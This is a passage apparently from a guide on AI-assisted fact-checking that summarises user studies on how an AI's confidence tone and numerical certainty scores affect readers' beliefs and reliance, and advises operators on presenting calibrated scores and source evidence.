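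Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI answers in a low-, medium- or high-confidence tone, with either a little or a lot of detail. Detailed answers in a medium-confidence tone changed beliefs most. Participants were more likely to move against the AI's position when it sounded unsure, and those who did had often misread which side it was on. Hedging a verdict can therefore make it harder to understand as well as less persuasive.

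### What readers do with a certainty score

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested numerical certainty scores. (Greta Warren led this study; Patrick Warren co-wrote the one on Grok.) Each of 208 participants saw eight claims with a model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents that opened beside the verdict. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

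The researchers varied certainty independently of correctness, so the percentage did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Participants still used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. They named certainty as a basis for only 31% of their decisions, and the evidence for 68%. Reading the evidence evidently helped, because they used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Explaining either the verdict or the model's uncertainty did not significantly change how often they relied on the model.

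Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the text on the same screen probably explains some of the difference, but these participants also knew that their task was to check claims.

The percentages could confuse readers. One claim, that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, came with the verdict "False" and a certainty of 31%. A reader could take that to mean the claim was probably true. Few readers would guess that the number came from how evenly the model had spread its probability between "True" and "False".

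An operator should therefore not show readers a raw confidence score, since even a meaningless score affects which verdicts they accept. If a score has passed a test on similar claims, the operator could show it and explain what it means, for example "In our tests, about 80 of every 100 verdicts with this score were right." None of these experiments compared a well-calibrated score with a poor one, so it is still unknown whether readers would make good use of a well-calibrated score.

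The passage that decides the claim should appear next to the verdict, with the name of its source. Warren and colleagues had removed the names, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source. If the score is too low to publish a verdict, the operator can report what the search found and what is missing. For the Eastmere post, before anyone had found the council minutes, the report might have read: "We can't confirm this. A newspaper reports that four of the twelve libraries have closed for good, but we found no record of temporary closures."
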